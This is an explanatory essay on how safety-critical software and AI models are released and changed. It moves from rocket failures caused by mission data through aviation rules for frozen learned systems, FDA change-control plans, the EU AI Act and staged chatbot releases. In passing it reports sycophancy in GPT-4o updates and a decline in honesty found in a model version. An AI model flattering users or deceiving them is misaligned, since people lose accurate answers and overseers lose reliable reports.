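On 28 November 2017, a Soyuz rocket launched from Vostochny, a new Russian launch site, with a weather satellite and 18 smaller ones. The Soyuz worked, but its upper stage, Fregat, turned the wrong way after separation and all 19 satellites were lost. Glavkosmos' *Roscosmos. Soyuz-2.1b Failure Investigation Commission Outputs* (2017), published by a subsidiary of the Russian space agency, attributes the failure to a hidden algorithm problem that had never appeared before. According to this official account, nobody had entered a wrong value. The flight was the first with this combination of launch-pad settings and flight directions for the rocket and the upper stage. The commission believed that the same launch might have succeeded in summer, or with different drop zones for the discarded stages.

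Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure* gives a more detailed explanation of the mechanism. The site compiled it from press and forum accounts before the commission reported, so it is less authoritative, but it is consistent with the official findings.

1. After lift-off, the Soyuz had to roll 174 degrees to face its direction of flight, much further than at other sites.
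2. Fregat had its own guidance system, with a reference axis offset by 10 degrees. Its angle was therefore 184 degrees.
3. Both systems returned their gyroscope platforms to zero by the shortest route. The Soyuz platform went back 174 degrees, while Fregat's went forward another 176 and arrived at 360.
4. A platform at 360 degrees points the same way as one at 0, but Fregat's computer registered it as a full turn away from its target.
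5. After separation, Fregat fired its thrusters to make up the difference. Some of its gyroscopes reached a hard stop after 60 degrees, and the stage lost its reference for direction. The main engine then fired while pointing the wrong way.

At the other launch sites both angles had always been below 180 degrees. Fregat had flown more than 60 times, but those flights were good evidence only for launches from the older sites, because they had never tested a larger angle. According to Interfax's *Nov 28 accident after launch from Vostochny caused by upper stage algorithm*, the first deputy head of the space agency told reporters that existing simulation methods could not have detected the error. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for space, rejected the commission's work as not fully objective because it did not explain how such a mistake could have happened. His objection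 was reasonable, since the limits of the usual simulations do not explain why engineers relied on them for a new launch site.

Ariane 501, the first flight of Ariane 5, had failed for a similar reason in June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the launcher broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), everything was normal until 36 seconds, when both inertial reference systems failed at the same time. Both ran the same software, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the number stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the conversion overflowed and both units shut down.

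Engineers had not tested Ariane 501's inertial reference units against the Ariane 5 trajectory before the flight. The code could not handle the new flight conditions, so correcting a data file would not have saved the rocket. In 2018 the code did handle the flight conditions, but another Ariane 5 went off course because of an error in a specification. A release procedure therefore has to check the flight-specific data against the mission and the old code against the new data.

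### Treating data as something to verify

The 1982 limit, the Centaur constant and the Ariane azimuth were all properly formatted numbers that the software accepted. Each was prepared for a particular mission and was not part of the basic program, and each got past checks that were better at finding faults in the program than errors in mission data. More testing of the code would not have caught any of them unless the tests used the actual numbers.

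An automatic check can reject values outside a normal range. A range set close to 0.05 would have stopped 1.61, and one drawn from earlier flights might have stopped the Centaur constant. A range check would have accepted the wrong azimuth, because 90 degrees was the usual value and the correct value, 70, was unusual. A simulated flight with the real data caught both Shuttle errors, but the Ariane simulator test did not cover the parameter that was wrong. The most reliable check on the azimuth would have been for someone to recalculate it from the planned orbit without looking at the specification.

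In civil aviation, this kind of data is covered by DO-178C, the 2011 standard that regulators use in approving airborne software. It defines a parameter data item as a set of values that influences how the software behaves without altering the executable program. Developers must manage the file of values as a separate configuration item and treat it as rigorously as the software that reads it. They must verify that each value is correct and consistent with the others. They may verify the file separately from the program only if they have shown that the program correctly handles any file that meets the stated structure and limits. Otherwise they must test the two together.

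A companion standard, DO-200B, covers the processing of aeronautical data such as navigation databases, which airlines update every 28 days. Under it, organisations that pass the data along between its origin and the aircraft must meet stated requirements for qualities such as accuracy, traceability and timeliness, and show that their processing has not corrupted the data.

Rules like these would have prohibited releasing the 1982 change on code inspection alone and required a test of the STS-8 transfer with both programs. They would also have classed the Centaur constant as safety-critical and required someone to verify it against the intended value. This is a considerable improvement on treating flight data as secondary to the software.

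Verification compares a value with a requirement, and the requirement may be wrong or easy to misread. In 1982 the number 1.61 matched the requirement and only the units differed, so a checker comparing digits would have approved it. On Ariane the specification itself was wrong, and copying it perfectly to the rocket would still have given an azimuth of 90 degrees. DO-200B has the same limit, since careful processing preserves mistakes in the source data. Arianespace's additional consistency checks are a sensible response because they compare the parameter with other facts about the mission. Verification also requires that someone can state the correct value in advance, which is possible for an azimuth but much harder for a language model's system prompt.

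Another weakness of checking data separately from code is that it is allowed only if the code has been tested over the whole permitted range. The Fregat algorithm presumably looked well tested after more than 60 flights, but the fault appeared only with a particular combination of settings. The Shuttle's 10,050 I-loads form about 50 million pairs, even before counting the different values each can take. One test run covers many pairs at once, but nobody can test every pair at every value. Picka and Glenn recommend running a comprehensive set of trajectories where computing power allows, and warn against using engineering judgement to choose a few representative cases.

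Late data makes both problems worse. Engineers can test the method for calculating a wind correction, and the limits on acceptable results, months ahead, but they cannot test the correction itself until they have measured the wind. On launch day they have time to check that the new numbers came from the approved method, fall within the limits and reached the right computer. They must show beforehand that the software behaves safely for every value within those limits. The STS-28 values exposed a fault that more than four years of earlier data had not revealed.

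## The case for freezing a model and requalifying every release

A neural network is a model built from many simple arithmetic steps, and its weights set what each step does. The program reads the weights as data, much like the Shuttle's I-loads. Mission engineers could work out what an I-load should be and check the actual value against it, but nobody can say what a particular weight should be, so engineers can't check the weights one at a time.

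Aviation authorities and the committees that write aviation standards would instead judge the trained network as a whole. Developers could train a model for as long as they like before release, but would then have to freeze it, control it like code, and put any later change back through the checks.

### Learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, divides AI systems by whether the designer still controls the algorithm in service. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) defines a learned system as one that is trained offline, checked before use, and unchanged in operation. A learning system keeps adapting in service. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning itself. It treats this as a low-priority research topic.

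The FAA lets a designer collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and issue an update, but "each new version is subjected to safety assurance". The agency accepts that this limits how often designers can issue updates.

A system that keeps learning moves away from the version that engineers tested, and it may get worse, for instance by learning a pattern that holds at only one airport. Freezing also helps keep responsibility clear. The FAA insists that AI is a tool and cannot be accountable, so the designer is normally answerable for what it does. It is easier to hold the designer responsible if the designer chose the version that is flying. When a whole fleet runs one version, a fault found on one aircraft is a known fault on all of them, as with the Shuttle's OI-33.

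The FAA calls learned systems fixed and deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page of the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. Both descriptions can be right. Training usually involves chance, such as the order in which the network sees its examples, so two runs on the same images produce different networks. But once its weights are fixed, an object-recognition network normally gives the same answer to the same picture if the software and hardware around it are also fixed. The FAA's approach therefore suits an image recogniser better than a chatbot whose answers vary.

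### Qualifying a runway detector

A network might find the runway in pictures from a camera on a small aircraft and draw a suggested approach path for the pilot, who still flies the landing. In Europe, its developer would turn to *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The paper covers systems that assist people or act under their full oversight, and visual landing guidance is one of its use cases. It applies only to models that are "frozen" at approval, not to those that learn in service. For the runway detector, its objectives amount to roughly these steps.

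1. The developer describes who will use the system, for what, and in which conditions. Here the conditions are daylight or dusk, a paved runway, visibility of at least 5 km and the last 5 km of the approach.
2. Engineers assess how much a failure would matter and assign a level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. EASA says that it will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B if they learned from labelled examples, and only level D if the examples had no labels. The detector only advises, so it might be at level C.
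3. The developer restates the conditions in terms that matter to the network, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, and gives each a range. One range may depend on another, so that dim light is acceptable only at short distances. Specialists review the result.
4. The developer sets requirements for the data, covering its origin, accuracy, labelling, protection from corruption and coverage of the conditions.
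5. People collect and label the images and divide them into three independent sets. The training set adjusts the weights, the validation set helps the developer during training, and the test set stays out of the way until the final checks.
6. The developer trains the network and uses the test set to find out how well it copes with images it has not seen.
7. Engineers convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer and test that form too.
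8. They join it to the camera and the display, verify the whole system, and arrange to record and monitor its performance in service. Monitoring includes detecting pictures from outside the declared conditions.

The first and last steps are close to ordinary aviation engineering, in which people work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's additions are mostly in the middle, where data and training replace programming.

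At approval the developer freezes the network's weights and layout, the steps that prepare each picture, the threshold for reporting a runway, the software that runs the network and the computer it runs on. It also makes sense to keep the data sets, labelling instructions and training settings, because without them nobody could later explain what the test results were about. EASA wants developers to treat models "like any other software, with strict version control", so that only tested and approved versions reach users.

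To check coverage, EASA suggests dividing the conditions into boxes and counting the images in each. Five bands of distance, four of light, four of visibility and three kinds of surface give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 boxes. A test set of 24,000 images would average 100 per box, but the box for a distant concrete runway in haze at dusk might contain six. EASA also asks for representative data, meaning images that follow the right distribution, and lists standard statistical tests for comparing distributions. The two aims can conflict, because if the developer fills every box equally, the overall score no longer measures performance in ordinary flying unless someone reweights it.

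Suppose the network finds the runway in all 24,000 images. By the arithmetic used for the clinic's letters, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the network misses the runway in fewer than one image in 8,000. But if the images came from only 300 landings, many are nearly identical, and the evidence is closer to 300 separate trials. The developer could then claim only that the network fails on fewer than one landing in 100.

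### What retraining reopens

After a year, pilots report that the detector is slow to find the runway at dusk, and the developer wants to retrain it with 4,000 more dusk images. Another customer wants to use it on snow-covered runways, which are outside the approved conditions. The table applies EASA's steps to both changes.

| Evidence for the first version | More dusk images, same conditions | Snow-covered runways added |
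|---|---|---|
| Description of the task and the pilot's role | Stands | Needs review, since the pilot may rely on the display more when snow hides the markings |
| Declared conditions and requirements | Stand | Reopened |
| Checks on the data | Reopened for the new images and for the balance of the whole set | Reopened, with new test images of snow |
| Test results for the network | Void; full retest | Void; full retest with snow included |
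| Tests on the aircraft's computer | Void; full retest | Void; full retest |
| Evidence for the camera and display | Stands if nothing around the network changes | Camera may need a check for glare |

Testing only dusk or only snow is not enough in either case. The Shuttle's level 6 testers knew which lines had changed, but retraining can alter every weight at once, and no identifiable part of the network handles only daylight landings.

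A high score on the old test set is also weaker evidence if the developer chose the new dusk images by studying the test pictures that the first version got wrong, because the test set has then influenced the training. A developer who expects to retrain often therefore needs a steady supply of fresh labelled images for testing.

Requalifying a release does not have to mean repeating the entire approval. The FAA says that its methods should include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for assuring a revision, though its roadmap does not supply them. Other regulators go further and approve some changes in advance. EASA also expects developers to monitor a frozen model for drift, in which conditions change while the model stays the same.

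### How far the rules have got

EASA had not finished these rules by late 2026. It presents its 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives that anticipates future requirements. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets the terms for the rulemaking and bases it on that paper, so the rules started from guidance written for frozen models. The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

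EASA (2026) did not list the second proposal when it summarised its recent work for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September. In June EASA (2026) had also released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

The FAA agrees the detailed criteria for learned systems with each applicant. It expects its existing rules, which require a system to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard, to be adequate for these systems. The roadmap scheduled the first papers for early 2026, to set out stable policy for particular uses, and gave no date for general guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report published in June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems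 with confidence.

Much depends on a joint standard, called ARP6983 by the American body SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The two organisations formed a committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* presents the committee's analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. The new standard is meant to provide a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning, and the FAA's roadmap lists the committee's work as a standard for learned systems. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. At the time, SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's listing gave the end of that year. As of late 2026, the final text does not appear to have been published.

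### A stable model that nobody can trace

The main objection is that freezing a model does not explain why it behaves as it does. In ordinary aircraft software, engineers derive the requirements at each level from the level above, so a reviewer can trace a piece of code back to the reason for it. The FAA acknowledges that in a learned system "those links are broken". The designer cannot write requirements that describe the inside of the network, so the trained algorithm takes the place of those requirements. No single weight corresponds to a task such as finding the runway in haze. A bit-for-bit comparison of the kind the Shuttle contractors made would prove that an aircraft carries the approved weights, but not that those weights are good.

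Suppose the runway detector depends on the white numbers painted at the end of the runway, because nearly every training image shows them. No requirement mentions the numbers, so no reviewer looks for the dependence, and the network fails at the first airfield that has resurfaced its runway and not yet repainted them. Freezing would keep this fault in every aircraft until somebody found it, as happened with the Shuttle's early errors.

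Supporters of this view respond by collecting other kinds of evidence. They limit where the system may operate, which forces the developer to write those limits down. If the engineers of the Fregat upper stage had declared the range of angles covered by earlier flights, the 184 degrees at Vostochny would have fallen outside it. Requirements on the data partly replace design requirements. An inspector who cannot trace a weight can still trace an image to its source, its label and the condition it represents. This matters because, according to EASA, a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Statistical tests then estimate how the network will perform on new images.

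The University of York's AMLAS method assembles such evidence into an assurance argument for one trained component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes a developer through six stages: the component's role in the safety of the whole system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* explains that the method includes argument patterns for the developer to fill in. For the detector, the argument might start from the claim that the display will not lead a pilot away from the runway, and work down to claims such as "the test images cover the declared conditions". After retraining, the developer can check which claims depended on the old weights. The method does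 not restore the evidence for those claims, but it requires the developer to state what replaces it, so an assessor can challenge a particular claim.

The reply is fairly convincing for a system like the detector, where the pilot can see the runway and ignore a bad suggestion, but it gets weaker as the stakes rise. Designers of large aircraft usually aim to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, and no test set is nearly large enough to demonstrate that rate. Testing does not demonstrate it for conventional software either. Authorities accept conventional software largely because people developed it in a disciplined way that others can trace, and a learned network lacks that kind of development. EASA's refusal to accept levels A and B for now is consistent with this, since it says some of the methods needed at the highest levels do not yet exist.

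Developers also have trouble meeting the objectives at lower levels. EASA says judging whether a data set is complete usually takes extensive expert work, and that nobody can list every possible background in an image. One method it describes uses a separate program to estimate whether a set of images comes from the intended conditions. The program must give a high probability to images from those conditions and a low one to others. It would probably reject pictures of open sea, but it might well accept a runway that looks normal except for its missing painted numbers.

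EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting the objectives. Even so, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that regulators still offer no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. The FAA finds innocuity the hardest thing to show, meaning that whatever a system does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm. In 2024 the FAA estimated that, with focused research, regulators might agree on methods for high-criticality learned systems in three to five years.

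## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

The developer of the runway detector could have guessed on the day of approval that it would later want to add dusk images. Makers of medical devices often know that more scans will arrive and that hospitals will buy new scanners, and they can usually say beforehand how they would test a retrained model. On the second view of release, a regulator should review the planned changes and the tests once, then let the developer make the changes without a new application each time. The developer would still freeze and check every version.

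Supporters argue that one-off approval suits products that stay the same. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without plans for approving changes in advance, regulatory review could become a bottleneck and delay useful improvements. There is also a safety argument. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation, and that the US database of device incidents cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy because such a decline is not a reportable event.

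### How the American plans work

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, a change that follows the plan needs no new application.

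Under the section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak device approved on the promise of a better one. If the FDA cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to an older one, it must remain equivalent. A competitor may claim equivalence only to the version that the FDA reviewed, not to one that the maker later changed under its plan. Otherwise new devices could reach the market by comparison with versions that no regulator had examined.

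The FDA's non-binding guidance describes what a plan should contain. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) was the first final edition for AI. The current edition, issued under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025), keeps the same three parts. It covers all three of the FDA's main routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

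The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. A change might improve accuracy by retraining on the same kind of input, let the device accept input from other makes of scanner, or adapt it to a group of patients within its approved population. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the changes, and whether every device will receive them.

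The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the method for each change:

- how the maker will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the engineers who train the model
- which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining
- which tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks fixed in advance
- how the maker will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results.

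The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The combined assessment matters because changes can be dangerous together, as the STS-41D fault showed. But the maker writes it before any of the changes exist, so it is a prediction.

A maker that departs from its authorised plan is in a worse legal position than one that never had a plan and applies for approval of each change. The FDA would generally treat the changed device as "adulterated and misbranded" and could ask a court to stop its sale. If a version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

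Unlike the aviation authorities, the FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves in use or adapt to one hospital. It asks for limits on how much automatic updates can change a device. A locally adapted device may suit a hospital's patients better, but local adaptation loses an advantage of the frozen release, because a fault found at one site may not exist at another.

### A worked example with new X-ray machines

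One of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads chest X-rays of hospital patients and moves an image up the radiologist's queue when a feeding tube seems to be in the wrong place. It works only with certain X-ray machines. The maker plans to retrain it on new images and extend it to more machines. The FDA gives no figures, so the figures below are invented.

The original device catches 90% of misplaced tubes. The plan specifies which machines can qualify, for example digital ones above a stated resolution. For each new machine, the maker must show with 95% confidence that the retrained model catches at least 85% of misplaced tubes. The model must also stay above that floor on the old machines and keep false alarms below an agreed limit.

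1. The maker gathers images from hospitals that use two new machines, P and Q. It trains on some of them and locks the images from other hospitals away for testing.
2. It retrains the model, freezes it and runs the tests on the old machines first. The model still catches 89% there and passes.
3. The test images from machine P include 400 misplaced tubes, and the model flags 364 of them, or 91%. Allowing for chance, its true rate is very probably above 88%, so it passes.
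4. The test images from machine Q include only 60 misplaced tubes, and the model flags 54, or 90%. With so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 82%, so it fails.
5. The maker releases the new version for machine P, updates the labelling and tells users. It records the failure on machine Q and does not release the device for it.

The floor is there to prevent release on thin evidence, so the model fails on machine Q even though its observed rate equals the original device's. The FDA permits the maker to test again if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan itself, but unlimited retesting would make the floor meaningless. A model that catches exactly 85% has about a 5% chance of passing one such test and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A good plan therefore also fixes the size of the test and the number of attempts.

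The floor also needs a fixed reference point, because if each release could be three percentage points worse than the one before, five releases could take the device from 90% to 75%. The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version.

The FDA's other hypothetical cases show where a plan stops.

| Planned change | What the maker then did | New application? |
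|---|---|---|
| Retrain a patient monitor to cut false alarms | Cut false alarms and kept detection within the agreed margin | No |
| Same | Found that the model could also predict a crisis before it began, and wanted to say so | Yes, the claim is new |
| Run skin-lesion software on phones with a good enough camera | Added two phones that met the specification | No |
| Same | Switched to a heat-sensing camera | Yes, the input is new |
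| Improve ventilator advice for one group of patients | Used a different standard for judging the right answer | Yes, the method differs from the plan |
| Retrain the feeding-tube reader | Taught it to spot collapsed lungs, equally accurately, from the same images | Yes, the function is new |

Some of the rejected versions might be safe. In the ventilator case, the change was on the list and only the test differed. The FDA approves a change and its test together, so replacing the test removes the basis for the approval.

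### How makers have used the plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 43 predetermined change control plans among the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The FDA granted the first in the third quarter of 2023. Outsiders can't always see what the FDA agreed to, because only 72% of the plans reported all four elements that the researchers looked for, which were a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment.

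*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Dabek's total averages about 265 devices a year, so the 168 were probably not all the devices authorised that year, and the two studies may also have read the public documents differently. Both found that the large majority of devices had no plan.

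Of the 28 plans, 15 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations of AI devices overall between 1995 and June 2026, and 76% of them were for radiology.

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is an example of software updated under a plan. It reads CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used the scan alone. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software uses version 1. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

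The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required version 2 to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 cases and version 1 found 34. The confidence interval for the difference was 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed easily, though the difference was not statistically significant.

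The margin was generous for a device that found only 41% of cases in this group. In principle, a version that found 32% could also have qualified if tested on enough patients. The test used the same 300 patients whose data had supported the approval of version 1. This allows a fair comparison between the versions, but, as with the runway detector, a test set gradually loses its value as it is reused. The update met the plan's conditions even though both versions found just 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

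### Substantial modification in European law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or hiring, to complete a conformity assessment before sale, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

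The outcome for the feeding-tube device would be much the same as in the United States. Extending it to machine P would be a planned change, while using it to detect collapsed lungs would give it a new purpose. If a hospital made the second change itself, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider, with the provider's duties.

The Act does not specify how detailed the advance description has to be, so a provider might write a long protocol with numerical minimums or a single line about periodic retraining. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* regards the FDA's plans as the most developed model to borrow from. The EU's separate law on medical devices has no equivalent, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add one. It also says that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices with a static model.

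Providers have more time to settle this than the Act first allowed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modifier's training run uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most capable class of model and a third of 10²³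 for others. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification.

For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. A company that fine-tuned the model with 10²² operations would use one six-thousandth of the original computation and would not become a provider of the model, however much the fine-tuning changed its behaviour. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to make a change rather than the effect of the change. Under the guidelines, a model that its original provider develops further is still the same model, so the provider has to keep its documentation up to date.

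### California's version

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning by the developer. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

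The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. This resembles a change plan that the developer writes for itself and nobody approves. Crossing the threshold also has lighter consequences than under the FDA's system or the EU's high-risk rules, because the developer has to publish information but does not have to wait for permission. A developer could set its threshold high and stay within the wording of the law, although others can criticise the published choice.

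### Listing the changes to a general-purpose model

The FDA's method works for the feeding-tube device because the device does one job, the right answer is usually clear, and an expert can say what would count as a failure. The maker can list the likely changes in a page or two, though even this list may be too short. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that plans cover only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI.

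A company that trains a general-purpose model is much worse placed to plan for changes in advance. It does not know all the ways customers will use the model, and a new training run can shift performance on any of them. A plan that set minimum scores for coding and mathematics might have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, despite the decline in honesty that OpenAI found. OpenAI could measure that decline, so it could have set a minimum for honesty too, but developers can set minimums only for failures they have already thought of.

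Medical regulation offers little experience to draw on. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. In March the agency had given one such device, RecovryAI's application for patients, a status that speeds up development and review but does not authorise sale.

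Supporters can reply that a plan does not have to list what will change inside a model if it fixes the use and the tests. For example, if the clinic's letter-sorter ran on a general-purpose model, its developer could plan to adopt each new version from the supplier that passes a fresh test on urgent letters. The FDA leaves some room for this, saying that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. Supporters can also point out that a change outside the plan goes through ordinary review, so an incomplete plan still saves some applications.

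The reply is persuasive for the letter-sorter, where every letter either was urgent or was not. It is weaker for a chatbot that advises patients, because nobody can write down every acceptable answer, and weaker still for the company that supplies the underlying model to thousands of different customers. Filing fewer applications can also do harm if a plan allows a change that a reviewer would have stopped. For example, the hardware test that stopped STS-41D came only after engineers had seen the timing problem, and a plan written years earlier would probably not have included it.

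## The case for frequent releases with monitoring and rollback

Most companies that build general-purpose models test a new version, give it to a small number of users, watch what happens, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. They do not repeat every check for every version or ask a regulator to approve a list of changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) records five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch in ChatGPT.

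Developers who release frequently argue that some faults appear only in use. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 100,000. A test of 3,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of including it, but about 50 of 5 million real conversations will be affected. Developers also tend to test for failures they have already imagined. OpenAI relies on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it knows about, and on real use to expose subtler problems such as a change in tone.

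The Shuttle's history gives some support to frequent releases, since 10 of the 17 most serious code errors were found when someone ran the software. But those runs were in laboratories and simulators, where a failure couldn't hurt anyone.

### From a test version to everyone

A supplier that changes its models often can offer them under two kinds of name. A snapshot name, which usually includes a date, always refers to the same model. A general name, such as one ending in "latest", refers to the newest version, and the supplier redirects it at each release. If the clinic's letter-sorter uses the snapshot name, it stays on version A until the clinic chooses to switch. With the general name, it moves to version B on the day the supplier redirects the name, which can amount to a silent update. People who use a chatbot through its app usually get the company's default version.

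Snapshots also make rollback possible, because a company can return only to a version it has kept in working order. But old versions take up computers and staff time, so suppliers eventually retire them. Customers then have to move to the replacement even if they have not finished testing it.

In 2025 OpenAI ran several checks on each candidate update to ChatGPT. In what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, staff tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts on model behaviour also talked to it, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, in which a model presents invented answers as fact, but used those results mainly to track progress. It ran extra tests on models that might be more capable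 than any before them, for example to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The last check was an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compared the two on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In a staged release, a company then gives the new version to gradually more users, pausing at each step to look for problems.

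Staging reduces the number of failures between the first report of a fault and the withdrawal of the version. If people notice and report one failure in ten, about ten failures still happen on average before the first report, whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. With the fault described above and a three-day response, a version that handles 5 million conversations a day would fail 150 more times after the report, and one that handles 500 million would fail 15,000 more times.

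Companies also stage releases by customer and by function. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

### Safety arguments that change after release

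Frequent releases fit badly with a safety case written only once. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises recent safety cases for advanced AI on these grounds. Most of them are about the decision to deploy and amount to saying that the developer tested the finished system and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example by firing birds into them, but their safety argument rests mainly on decisions they made throughout the design. Safety engineers call a case that nobody reopens after approval "shelf-ware".

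Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the idea as software that links each claim in the argument to the current state of the system and helps people revise the argument when that state changes. The links use safety performance indicators, which are numbers measured in service and compared with a limit fixed in advance. In this invented example, the clinic receives 2,000 letters a week, 100 of them urgent, and part of its case might look like this.

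| Claim | Indicator | Limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B misses fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000 | Urgent letters in the tenth of unflagged post that a nurse reads each Friday | None allowed | The clinic returns to version A and reopens the claim |
| The post still resembles the test letters | Share of letters from hospitals that were not in the test sample | 5% | Testers run B on fresh letters from those hospitals |
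| The clinic runs what the testers ran | Nightly record of the model's name and settings | No difference from the baseline | Staff sort the letters by hand until someone explains the difference |

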